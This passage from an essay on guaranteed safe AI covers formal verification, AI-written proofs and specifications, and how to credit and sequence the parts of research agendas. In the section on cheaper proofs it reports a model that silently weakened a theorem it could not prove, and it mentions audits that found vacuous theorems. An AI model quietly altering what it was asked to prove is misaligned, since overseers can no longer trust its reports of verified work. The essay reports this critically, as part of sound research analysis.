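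Level 5 of the world model is a partial exception. A sorting program should return a sorted list whatever the world is like, so the proof needs no model of the world beyond the assumption that the computer works. Most verified software is close to this case, and most of the recent progress has been in software.

### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that its software was free of certain kinds of internal bugs, but they had no proof that it would land. By one analysis, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect verification would not have reduced the other 80%.

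Dickson also thinks that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus does to a person, he argues, would require simulating years of activity in a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell. The prediction would also require measuring the body's initial state, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

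One commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had replaced the proposal with a much harder one, since checking whether a synthesiser is making a pathogen on a list doesn't require simulating bodies. Another pointed out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable instead of verifying whatever already exists. Both replies seem right for safety cases about mechanical systems such as locks and synthesisers, but they work by narrowing the goal.

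For broader goals, the framework relies on deliberately imprecise models. A model of the grid could allow demand to be anything between 30 and 45 gigawatts, and the verifier would have to show that the schedule is safe for every value in that range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself be a very advanced AI. However, a range wide enough to be safe may be too wide for any useful schedule to pass. The right limits for the range also depend on facts about the world that the verifier can't establish.

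The proposal also includes monitoring the system while it runs, with a simpler backup that takes over if the observations stop matching the model. Proofs that cover only short periods reduce n in the formula above. Monitoring would probably have helped with the batteries if the backup could act before the line overloaded. But the backup needs its own model and specification, and an error that the two models share could make both systems fail.

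In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) raise a difficulty specific to machine learning. An autonomous vehicle models its surroundings with a learned perception system, and nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model by the standards of traditional safety engineering. Level 4 of the framework would avoid this problem, but it would need immense computation. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

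### Objections to the specification

Many specifications would have to mention harm, and the framework includes a starting definition. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, when an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose the controller cuts off a town's power for an hour when it could have imported electricity. This harms the residents if the default is an uninterrupted supply, but not if the default already allows for winter blackouts. The definition takes the default as given, so whoever writes the specification still has the hard task of choosing it. Dalrymple and colleagues call applying the definition in a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

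Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false content wouldn't cover it. Prohibiting misleading content instead would require a model of whoever sees it.

The published reply is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the problem isn't unique to this one. That is a fair answer when comparing agendas, but it doesn't make this agenda more likely to succeed. The more constructive replies are that safety is sometimes easier to define for a whole system, such as a car, than for a component, such as its object detector, and that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidate specifications conflict.

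The history of aviation suggests that this part deserves more attention than the framework gives it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the traditional process for critical systems into eight steps and find only three in guaranteed safe AI. Two of the missing steps are hazard analysis, which identifies what could lead to harm, and requirements validation, which checks that the safety requirements cover all of those hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews and testing for it. They trace all the failures to requirements validation, sometimes together with earlier steps. In the fatal Boeing 737 MCAS crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

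This is good evidence about where carefully engineered systems fail. It is weaker evidence that verification will be the easy part for AI, because aircraft engineers understand how their software works, and Bloomfield and Rushby think verification is difficult for learned systems. Their list also shows that the number of parts depends partly on how they are counted. If hazard analysis and validation are separate problems that can fail independently, more than three parts must all succeed for the agenda to work.

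### Objections to the verifier

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that nobody can usefully verify a large network. Existing tools can't come close to verifying even a model with a few billion parameters. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof, but the conclusions would not apply to the network that actually runs.

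Under the framework, the proof can instead be about the AI's output. In the grid example, the verifier checks tomorrow's schedule without examining the network that wrote it. Developers could also replace networks with ordinary software that is easier to verify, although Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete at the tasks machine learning does best.

Checking outputs avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network, but it makes the world model more important, because the verifier now has to predict what the schedule will do to the grid. Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework as a whole also just relocates the difficulty ("you've just moved it around a bit"). He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions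 explicit, so regulators and outsiders can challenge them.

### Proofs have become cheaper

In 2024, proof looked like a serious obstacle because verifying even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of this work. Proof is well suited to AI because a small, reliable program, perhaps only a few hundred lines long, can check what an unreliable AI writes, and a failed attempt wastes only time.

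That hope now looks justified for mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. Another system, Gauss, produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. People had prepared a detailed plan for the 8-dimensional case, but Gauss worked from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one.

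Software has been harder. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, a verification language with a lot of built-in automation, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Those tasks were individual functions. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write and verify 43 whole repositories in Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 repositories, and ten were too hard for every agent tested. The agents tended to work on one specification at a time instead of building the library of reusable results they needed. Proving large systems correct therefore isn't easy yet, although it is clearly getting easier.

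Ye and colleagues supplied the specifications. People had reviewed them by hand, but some were still wrong. The benchmark revealed the errors because it also accepted proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code violated it.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) is now the clearest test of what limits verified software. It gives each of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects a formal specification, a verified solution and a set of axioms, which are assumptions about how the surrounding code behaves. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the issues without a specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of those that failed, like the grid's specification, constrained only part of the required behaviour.

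The agents that prepared the benchmark could see the known solution and its tests, so the 95% figure shows the value of a correct specification, but not that anyone could have written it before the solution was known. Fixing bugs is also a favourable case, because the behaviour requested in a bug report is much clearer than what people mean by harm.

For the same reason, a theorem can look more impressive than it is. The Lean project (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem it displays is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. This property is useful, but a "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also have it, as long as the decompressor did the same.

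AI systems sometimes change a theorem when they can't prove it. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a model that got stuck on one step of a proof and silently dropped a condition from the statement. The problem surfaced only when the weakened result failed to support the main theorem. Mistakes in statements are common even in shared benchmarks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that an audit found hundreds of defects, including theorems that are true only because their conditions can never be met.

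Some people expect AI to make specifications easy to write as well. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) treats the effort of writing both specifications and proofs as something AI is already removing. Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) offers some support for this. Its agents wrote their own specifications for three codebases, proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But a specification can expose a bug by getting one property right, while a guarantee needs a specification that leaves out nothing important. Leo de Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), is optimistic for another reason. He thinks good engineers know what they want to build, but proving it correct takes too many resources. Engineers may know what they want from a compression library, but this seems less true of a chatbot that should never give harmful advice.

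Making proofs easier to produce does help indirectly with specifications. Ma and colleagues had AI auditors try to write bad programs that still satisfied each specification, and every success exposed a gap. The same method would have exposed the flaw in the grid's specification, since an auditor could have proposed the schedule that cuts off the town. Someone would still have to recognise that schedule as bad, but recognising a bad example is easier than writing a complete rule in advance.

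The world model benefits least from AI assistance. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes AI filling in the proofs while people concentrate on formalising the right physical objects. This speeds up reasoning within a theory but doesn't show that the theory fits a particular power grid. In *SWE-Proof*, the nearest thing to a world model is the set of axioms, which Ma and colleagues tested by running the real code on many inputs and rejecting any axiom that failed once. An engineer can't test a model of a power grid or a population that way. Dickson predicted that AI would help with proof well before it helped with modelling and specification, and the evidence so far supports his prediction for the physical world.

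## The view that a part counts only through the odds of the whole

Suppose, with invented numbers, that easier proof has raised the verifier's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9, while the world model and the specification have stayed at 0.2 each. The chance that all three succeed has then risen from 0.02 to 0.036. On the strictest view of credit, all the work on proof was worth exactly that rise of 1.6 percentage points multiplied by the value of the finished guarantee.

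If reaching the goal is worth V and stopping anywhere short of it is worth nothing, then the agenda is worth V times the odds of completing the whole, and an event can change the agenda's value only by changing those odds. The calculation doesn't include how difficult the work was or how many parts are already finished. Anyone who accepts that the payoff is all-or-nothing, and that an uncertain payoff is worth its value times its probability, must accept this conclusion. Most critics of the view deny that an unfinished agenda is worth nothing. People who accept that premise can still draw the wrong lessons from it, because "credit" has several meanings.

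### What one solved part adds

For independent parts, the odds of the whole are P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Solving part i replaces pᵢ with 1, so the odds become P divided by pᵢ, which is the product of all the other chances. In the example with parts A, B and C, whose chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2:

| Part solved | Odds before | Odds after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
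| C | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

Reliability engineers have used the same quantity since 1969, when the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it as a measure of a component's importance to a system. *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand, gives three equivalent definitions. Birnbaum's measure is the rate at which the system's reliability changes as one component's reliability changes. It is also the difference between the system's reliability when the component works and when it fails. The third definition is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if this one works and fails if it fails. Part C is critical when A and B are both solved, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. In a series system, the least reliable component always scores highest.

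The last column of the table is what Rausand calls improvement potential, which is Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the component's chance of failure. Since engineers can rarely make a component perfect, he also suggests calculating the gain from a realistic improvement, which is closer to what a research grant pays for. Making A certain would raise the odds by 0.01, and so would raising C's chance from 0.2 to about 0.22.

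The formula also applies to the estimates of ARC's executive director, who puts the chance that finding explanations is tractable at less than 50% and the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If those goals require finding explanations to be tractable, learning that it is tractable should raise the 10% to more than 20%, because 0.1 divided by anything below 0.5 is more than 0.2. The chance of reaching a goal given a part it requires is P divided by pᵢ, by the definition of conditional probability, whether or not the parts are independent. Independence does matter for calculating P as a product and for Birnbaum's rate of change, which Rausand warns is not usable when components have common causes of failure.

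### News, effort and fair shares

When a team solves C, everyone should raise their estimate of the whole from 0.09 to 0.45. That increase measures how good the news is, but it is a poor measure of what the team's attempt was worth. Before the attempt, there was a 0.2 chance that the estimate would rise to 0.45 and a 0.8 chance that it would fall to zero, which averages to the original 0.09. People who made that original estimate had already assumed that somebody would try.

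Valuing the attempt means comparing the odds of the whole with what they would have been if the team had done something else. If nobody else would have worked on C, the odds without the team were zero, so the attempt added 0.09. By the same reasoning, the attempts on A and B also added 0.09 each. Solving a hard part raises the odds more, but a hard part is less likely to be solved, and when the whole needs every part, these two effects cancel. Per researcher-year, the attempt on A, the easy part, added 0.09, while the attempt on C added 0.0225.

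This isn't a reason to fund A alone, since each figure assumes that the other two attempts go ahead and that nobody else would do the work. The second assumption is least plausible for easy parts. If other people would have given A a 0.8 chance anyway, the team raised it only to 0.9, and its effort added 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. In general, the value of effort on a part is the change in that part's chance of success multiplied by the chance that all the other parts succeed.

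The three attempts in the example add 0.09 each, or 0.27 in total, although the agenda's odds are only 0.09. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives this overcounting as one objection to measuring a person's impact against what would have happened without them. In one of his examples, a life is saved only if a charity, a researcher who evaluates it, a philosopher who makes it popular and a donor all play their part, so each can claim credit for a whole life. He prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, which gives each of them a quarter of the credit.

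The rule takes every possible order in which the participants could join and averages what each one adds on joining. If A, B and C have all been solved, the first two to join add nothing, and the last adds the entire payoff. Each part comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third. It makes no difference that C took four times as much work as A and was far less likely to succeed, because all the parts have the same role in a pure AND. One of Shapley's conditions for the rule is symmetry, which lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science explain as meaning that only a player's role in the game should matter.

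The equal split depends on who counts as a player. If researchers describe C as two necessary problems, each of the four problems gets a quarter of the credit, so C's workers receive half. If each of the seven researcher-years counts as a separate indispensable player, C receives four sevenths. Sempere finds the same effect when he divides a government into ten agencies, all of them necessary for a vaccination programme. The choice would matter for guaranteed safe AI, where Dalrymple and colleagues count three parts and Bloomfield and Rushby would add more.

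Sempere thinks people should also use Shapley values to decide what to work on. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 that needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. If each expects the others to join, each sees a choice between adding 100 and adding 10, so they all join and together produce 100 instead of 200. Someone who counted only a fair share of the joint project would compare 5 with 10 and choose the separate project.

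That is a danger for agendas that need every part, because every participant can truthfully say that the whole result depended on them. However, the fair share gives the wrong answer once other people can no longer change their plans. If nineteen people have already committed to the joint project, the twentieth adds 100 by joining, and would waste the other nineteen's work by declining because 5 is less than 10. Someone who can plan for the whole group needs neither rule and can compare 100 with 200. A funder considering a new agenda is closer to that position, and should compare the full cost of all the parts with the full payoff. A funder considering the last missing part of an agenda should count the whole rise in the odds.

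### Increasing returns

Solving C raises the odds by 0.36 if A and B are both still open, by 0.72 if only B has been solved, and by 0.80 if both have been solved. Parts that are all necessary are *complements*, meaning that progress on one makes progress on the others more valuable. Most investments have diminishing returns, and it is easy to apply habits learned from them where they don't fit.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) gives the standard economic model of this. It is named after the O-rings whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In the model, a product requires n tasks with one worker on each, and a worker's skill q is the expected fraction of the product's value that remains after that worker's task. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. A slightly better worker on one task is therefore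 worth more when the workers on the other tasks are good, so firms that already have skilled workers bid the most for another, and skilled workers end up working together.

Suppose two firms have two tasks each, and four workers have skills of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. If each firm hires one strong and one weak worker, total output is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. If one firm hires both strong workers and the other hires both weak ones, total output is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06.

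Kremer was explaining wages and national incomes, and he notes that each of the patterns he cites could have other causes. Applying his model to research funding is an extrapolation, and the fit is imperfect in at least one way. In the model, two mediocre workers can't replace one good one, while a funder can often pay a second team to try the same problem. But the complementarity comes from multiplying the parts' odds of success, which applies to any agenda that needs all its parts.

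The complementarity between parts favours concentrating money on one agenda. With two independent agendas, each made up of two parts that have a 0.5 chance of being solved, a funder could pay to solve one part of each. Each agenda would then have a 0.5 chance of being completed, and the chance of completing at least one would be 0.75. If the funder instead paid to solve both parts of the same agenda, that agenda would certainly be completed. The expected number of completed agendas would also be higher, at 1.25 rather than 1.

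No funder can buy a solution with certainty, so the comparison is exaggerated. Suppose instead that a grant raises a part's chance of being solved from a to b. With two grants in the same agenda, the chance that at least one agenda is completed is 1 − (1 − b²)(1 − a²). With one grant in each, it is 1 − (1 − ab)². The first chance is larger by (b − a)².

So concentrating always wins in this setting, but its advantage depends heavily on how much each grant raises a part's chance. If a grant raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.8, concentrating is worth an extra 0.09. If it raises the chance only to 0.55, the advantage is 0.0025, and almost any other consideration could outweigh it, such as wanting to learn about both fields. The case for concentrating is therefore strong for a large funder that can transform a small research area, but weak for someone who pays for one researcher among fifty.

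A second consequence of this view is that funders should sometimes give nothing. Parts A and B together cost 3 researcher-years. If a funder can afford only those 3 and nobody will ever attempt C, the funder would probably succeed at each part but have no chance of reaching the goal. With 7 researcher-years, the same funder would have a 0.09 chance. A small funder therefore needs to know who will pay for the remaining parts before paying for the first, and should give nothing if nobody will. Several small funders could avoid this problem by pledging money that becomes due only when others have covered the rest.

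Funders who go ahead must divide the money between the parts. Hwang (2005), in *A Hierarchy of Importance Indices*, surveys measures like Birnbaum's and recommends that a fixed budget for improving a system go first to the more important components, which in a series system are those most likely to fail. But this ranking leaves out cost. Raising C's chance of success by one percentage point is worth 4.5 times as much as raising A's by one point, so C is the better purchase only if a point there costs less than 4.5 times as much. This rule helps decide where to put more effort, but not which part to attempt first.

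### Rewarding researchers for parts

A researcher whose career depends on publications has different incentives. If each solved part makes one paper, a researcher-year yields 0.9 papers when spent on A, 0.25 on B and 0.05 on C, so the easy part yields eighteen times as many papers as the hard one. Once someone has solved A, solving it again earns no credit, but other agendas also have easy parts.

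Suppose a field has ten independent agendas like the example, and somebody will attempt every part of each. The chance that at least one of the ten reaches its goal is 0.61. Solving the easy part in all ten would give researchers ten successes to report but raise that chance only to 0.65. Solving the hard part in just one would raise it to 0.76.

Rewarding researchers only for reaching the goal can slow their progress toward it, as Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) show in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*. In their model, researchers work on a large project that is complete only when every task in it is solved, and the reward for each task goes to the first person who publishes its solution. A researcher who solves one task may keep the solution secret to get a head start on the next. If the tasks come in sequence and only the final one carries a reward, each researcher's best strategy is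 secrecy. The researchers then repeat one another's work, and with enough tasks, the project takes longer by a factor proportional to the number of researchers.

Intermediate rewards solve the problem, and they needn't be very large. In one example, two equally able researchers face two tasks, the first half as hard as the second. Both will publish the first solution immediately if it earns more than a quarter of the reward for the second. For projects of any structure, rewarding tasks in proportion to their difficulty is enough to make immediate publication an equilibrium, meaning that no researcher gains by being the only one to keep a solution secret.

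In this model, a part's difficulty is the expected time to solve it. If every new attempt at C has the same 0.2 chance, C takes 20 researcher-years on average, against 4 for B and about 1.1 for A, and rewards should be proportional to those times. A year of work would then earn the same expected reward on any part, which would remove the bias towards easy ones. Paying researchers by the odds of the whole after their part succeeds (0.10 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.45 for C) would not remove it, because that compensates them for the risk of failure but not for the extra time the harder parts take. But the model assumes that every part can eventually be solved with enough effort. If C may have no solution, there is no finite expected time on which to base the reward.

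Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, find a drawback of intermediate rewards that Banerjee and colleagues' model leaves out. Researchers in the 2016 model can leave the problem and return to their ordinary work. When partial results earn credit, some researchers who would otherwise have stayed until the end may leave after the easy stages. If those researchers are important enough, sharing partial results delays the solution. This looks like a plausible risk for alignment, where people who are good at the easy parts have plenty of other things to do.

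Both papers are theoretical, and neither has data on how alignment researchers behave. Their findings are compatible. Rewards for parts are needed to get results shared, but overly generous rewards for the easy parts encourage people to stop there. The best reward for a part also doesn't have to equal its contribution. Kleinberg and Oren show in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. So someone who holds that a solved A was worth only 0.01 can consistently want the people who solved it to be paid and promoted, because the 0.01 measures progress toward the goal, while a reward has to be judged by what it leads people to do next.

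### If nobody knows the probabilities

Nobody has measured the chance that ARC will find explanations or that someone will write an adequate world model of a city, so the formula has to multiply guesses. Some of its conclusions, however, require much less information than those probabilities.

If people can agree only on which part is least likely to succeed, they still know which part's success would raise the odds of the whole most. This remains true in some agendas that have alternatives within their parts. *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* (2016) shows that, by both Birnbaum's measure and one based on covariance, a component in series with a larger block is at least as important as any component in the block that is equally or more reliable. A required part with no alternatives therefore matters at least as much as any route within another part, provided that route is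 at least as likely to work.

The formula also requires less knowledge of the hard part, C, than it appears to. The odds after solving C are A's chance times B's chance, so they don't depend on C's chance, which is the most uncertain of the three. Even if C's chance could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.4, solving it would raise the odds by between 0.27 and 0.43.

When progress on some parts takes more effort than on others, deciding where to work requires knowing how much more valuable one part is than another, as well as their ranking. If the three chances were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the parts would be in the same order as before, but an extra hundredth on C would be worth only 1.125 times as much as an extra hundredth on A. Effort should then go wherever progress takes the least work, which may well be the easy part.

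For someone who has no idea which part is harder, Birnbaum's measure scores every part equally, so it gives no reason to work on one rather than another. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) describes two ways of scoring components whose reliabilities are unknown. Birnbaum's sets every chance to one half, which gives each part in the three-part example a score of 0.25. The statisticians Barlow and Proschan instead averaged the score over all chances from 0 to 1, assuming the same chance for every component, which gives each part a third. That is also each part's Shapley value. *Computing system signatures through reliability functions* (2012) notes that the Barlow-Proschan measure and the Shapley value coincide for components with independent and identically distributed lifetimes.

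The decision to fund an agenda at all depends on the actual chances of success for each part, and errors in them multiply. Someone who overestimates each of three chances by 50% will overestimate the odds of the whole by a factor of more than three. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 researcher-years. At odds of 0.09 the agenda is worth 9 researcher-years and the attempts take 7, so it is just worth funding. If A's chance could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, the agenda is worth between 8 and 10, and the decision stays the same. If C's chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the agenda is worth between 4.5 and 13.5, and the funder can't tell whether to go ahead. Rausand advises engineers to start with rough estimates and then spend most of their time getting better data on the most important components. Here that would mean finding out more about C before funding all three.

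## The view that the part most likely to fail should come first

A funder who starts all three parts of the example at once and lets every attempt run its course will use 7 researcher-years. Funding one part at a time and stopping at the first failure takes fewer researcher-years on average, because the remaining parts are never started. The order of the parts doesn't change the chance of reaching the goal, since the goal needs A, B and C. It only affects how much work researchers do before they find out that a plan won't work.

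Most people start with what they already know how to do. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Jacob Steinhardt (2018) says he used to do this as a machine-learning researcher. He would finish the easy parts of a project, then hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. For instance, he might spend a while making sure an algorithm had the right statistical properties, then realise it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. Most of the early work was wasted because a new plan needed different easy parts.

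Astro Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, gives similar advice from running X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. He imagines a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He argues that the team should spend no time on the pedestal, but that some people will build it first because the boss will eventually ask for a progress report, and a well-made pedestal looks better than a list of reasons why monkeys can't talk. Researchers who can publish a paper for each part they solve have the same incentive to start with the easy parts.

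Teller's real example is Foghorn, an X project to turn seawater into carbon-neutral liquid fuel. Making the fuel was relatively straightforward, so the team concentrated on whether the fuel could compete on price within five years, and eventually ended its own project. DLD's *Radical Innovation* describes another X team that spent hours explaining to Teller why he should shut down years of their work. These stories show that a laboratory can persuade people to abandon their own projects, but nobody knows how many of the abandoned projects would have succeeded.

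### Dividing the chance of failure by the cost

"Hardest first" ignores how long each part takes. Suppose that parts i and j are next to each other in the plan, with chances of success pᵢ and pⱼ and costs cᵢ and cⱼ. Doing i first has an expected cost of cᵢ + pᵢcⱼ, because the team attempts j only if i succeeds. Doing j first costs cⱼ + pⱼcᵢ. Rearranging the terms shows that i should come first if

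(1 − pᵢ)/cᵢ > (1 − pⱼ)/cⱼ.

Swapping two neighbours doesn't change the expected cost of any other part. The team has already done the earlier parts, and it reaches the later ones only if both i and j succeed. So swapping any neighbouring pair that breaks the inequality lowers the plan's expected cost. The cheapest order therefore sorts the parts by chance of failure divided by cost, highest first. For A, B and C, these ratios are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2.

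| Order | Expected researcher-years |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (easiest first) | 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.45 × 4 = 4.6 |
| C, B, A (hardest first) | 4 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.5 |
| B, C, A (highest ratio first) | 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1 |

Doing the hardest part first is only an approximation, and here it is hardly better than doing the easiest part first. C is more likely to fail than B, but finding out whether it fails takes twice as long.

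The rule comes from factory inspection. According to Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, Price posed the problem in 1959 for a series of tests that a product must pass, and thought it required comparing every possible order. Ten tests have about 3.6 million possible orders. Mitten proved a year later that sorting the tests by the ratio is enough. When any one success is enough, the corresponding rule is to start with the test that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost (Ünlüyurt, 2025, *Sequential testing problem*). An agenda that needs every part but has alternatives within each part would use both rules.

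In the example, the best order saves only 11% compared with easiest first. The saving is much larger when a plan has many routine parts and one doubtful one. Suppose ten parts each have a 0.95 chance of success, an eleventh has a 0.1 chance, and each takes a researcher-year. The work then takes 8.6 researcher-years on average if the doubtful part comes last, and 1.8 if it comes first.

Even a small reduction in expected work can decide whether an agenda is worth funding. If reaching the goal is worth 100 researcher-years and C's chance of success is only 0.1, the agenda is worth 4.5 researcher-years, too little to justify spending 7. Doing the parts one at a time in the order B, C, A reduces the expected work to 4.05 researcher-years, so the agenda is worth starting. In the order A, B, C, the expected work is 4.6 researcher-years, which is more than the agenda is worth.

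Teller's advice to ignore the pedestal fits the rule if the pedestal is certain to succeed, because a part that can't fail goes last however little time it takes. But suppose building the pedestal takes a day and has a 2% chance of failing, while training the monkey takes ten years and has a 99.9% chance of failing. The rule then puts the pedestal first. This looks absurd mainly because it wouldn't take ten years to discover that a monkey can't recite Shakespeare.

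### Failures that show themselves midway

Steinhardt gives an example of two tasks that must both succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and the hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because the hard task can be skipped if the easy one fails. Doing the hard task first saves an average of only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes, so the easy task should come first. If the hard task took 2 hours, it should come first.

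This calculation assumes that nobody learns whether a task has failed until its allotted time is up. Steinhardt also considers the case where a fatal obstacle can appear at any moment, with a constant chance per minute of work until one does. If a task takes time T and succeeds with probability p, its failure rate λ satisfies e^(−λT) = p, so λ = −ln(p)/T. The rate is about 0.0035 per minute for the easy task and about 0.0038 for the hard task, so under this assumption the hard task should come first.

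The rule hasn't changed. Because a team stops when it meets an obstacle, the average time it spends on a task falls from T to (1 − p)/λ, and dividing the chance of failure by this expected time gives λ. The order makes little difference, since the work takes about 169 minutes with the hard task first and 170 with the easy one first. Under the original assumption, the better order took 246 minutes, so finding out about failures sooner saves over an hour, compared with a minute or two from choosing the right order.

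With a constant failure rate for each part, the best order in the running example also changes, to C, B, A. This order takes an expected 2.4 researcher-years, compared with 2.5 for B, C, A and 3.1 for A, B, C, so "hardest first" is exactly right under this assumption. Actual research is probably somewhere between the two assumptions, since some obstacles appear within days and others only when a finished result doesn't work as needed.

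### Testing a part before trying to solve it

If early signs of failure are valuable, it makes sense to look for them deliberately. Steinhardt recommends de-risking every part as far as possible before trying to complete any of them. In one of his examples, a researcher wants to train a model on a large dataset that takes a lot of work to prepare. Training can't start without data, but the researcher can download a few thousand examples and check by hand whether they look suitable.

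If one part of a system is difficult to build, a researcher can temporarily replace it with a stand-in that cheats, for example by looking up the correct answers. If the system still performs badly, building the real part won't fix it. Steinhardt warns against using a stand-in for the part that causes most of the doubt, since the experiment then doesn't test that part. It may be better to use stand-ins for the other parts instead.

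Simplified cases also help, such as a slow brute-force program that shows whether a result is possible before anyone writes a fast one. In theoretical work, he tries to refute a claim before trying to prove it, either by simulation or by looking for counterexamples. A good counterexample can rule out a whole technique. If a proof would work equally well under two assumptions, a counterexample under either one shows that the technique fails under both. The auditors who tried to write bad programs that satisfied *SWE-Proof*'s specifications did something similar.

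In the running example, suppose a test of C takes a quarter of a researcher-year. It never rejects C if C is going to succeed, and it detects half of the cases in which C is going to fail. C passes with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and its chance of success then rises from 0.2 to one third. Doing the test first, followed by B, C and A, costs

0.25 + 0.6 × (2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × ⅓ × 1) = 2.75

researcher-years. This is 1.35 less than the best order without the test, although the test misses half of the failures. Changing from easiest first to the best order saved only 0.5.

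Steinhardt's evidence for his method is his own record. He made little progress for more than a year before adopting it and then finished a project every four months on average. He acknowledges that other changes contributed, and there was no comparison group. He also says the probabilities in his examples are made up, and he sorts real tasks only into rough groups by their chance of success. But his practical advice doesn't need precise numbers, because a test that takes little effort is worth running on a very doubtful part under almost any estimate.

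### Where ARC should start

*Returning to ARC* calls the agenda an ambitious bet that attacks the core difficulties in alignment directly. Steinhardt and Teller recommend this attitude, but it is harder to say which of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) problems should come first. The earlier ARC post called three steps very difficult: formalising explanations, finding them, and checking whether a particular behaviour is due to a particular explanation. Its author expected significant progress on formalising and checking within six months, but had no simple reason to think finding explanations was tractable. If the steps took similar amounts of work and ARC could do them in any order, finding explanations would come first.

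ARC can't do the parts in just any order, because a search needs a definition of what to search for. Many projects have constraints like this. Drug companies, for example, must test on animals before humans. *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* (Rostami, Creemers and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four tests, in which test 1 must come before test 4.

| Test | Chance of success | Cost | Chance of failure divided by cost |
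|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 40 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The order 1, 4, 2, 3 has the lowest expected cost, 8.42, compared with 30.6 for the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Test 1 reveals little, and its own ratio would place it after test 2, but it comes first because it allows the team to run test 4. A fairly easy part can therefore deserve priority if the team needs it to test a hard one. Finding the best order can be computationally intractable when there are many parts and complicated constraints, but people planning an agenda with five or six parts can compare all the orders.

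This is also the best defence of ARC's work on random networks, which have learned nothing that needs explaining. In Steinhardt's terms, ARC has replaced its most doubtful part with a stand-in. That is a reasonable first step, because ARC needs an estimator before it can tell whether an explanation improves the estimates. Further gains on random networks would be less informative than a result on even a very small trained network with some structure to find.

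ARC's researchers have also disagreed about when to tackle empirical regularities, the facts that a network has absorbed from its data. This timing was Matolcsi's main objection to ARC's plans, and ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections. While at ARC, he noticed that colleagues often postponed the hardest questions until they had dealt with empirical regularities, but were avoiding the regularities because they didn't know how to make progress on them. He thought the project was most likely to fail at handling empirical regularities.

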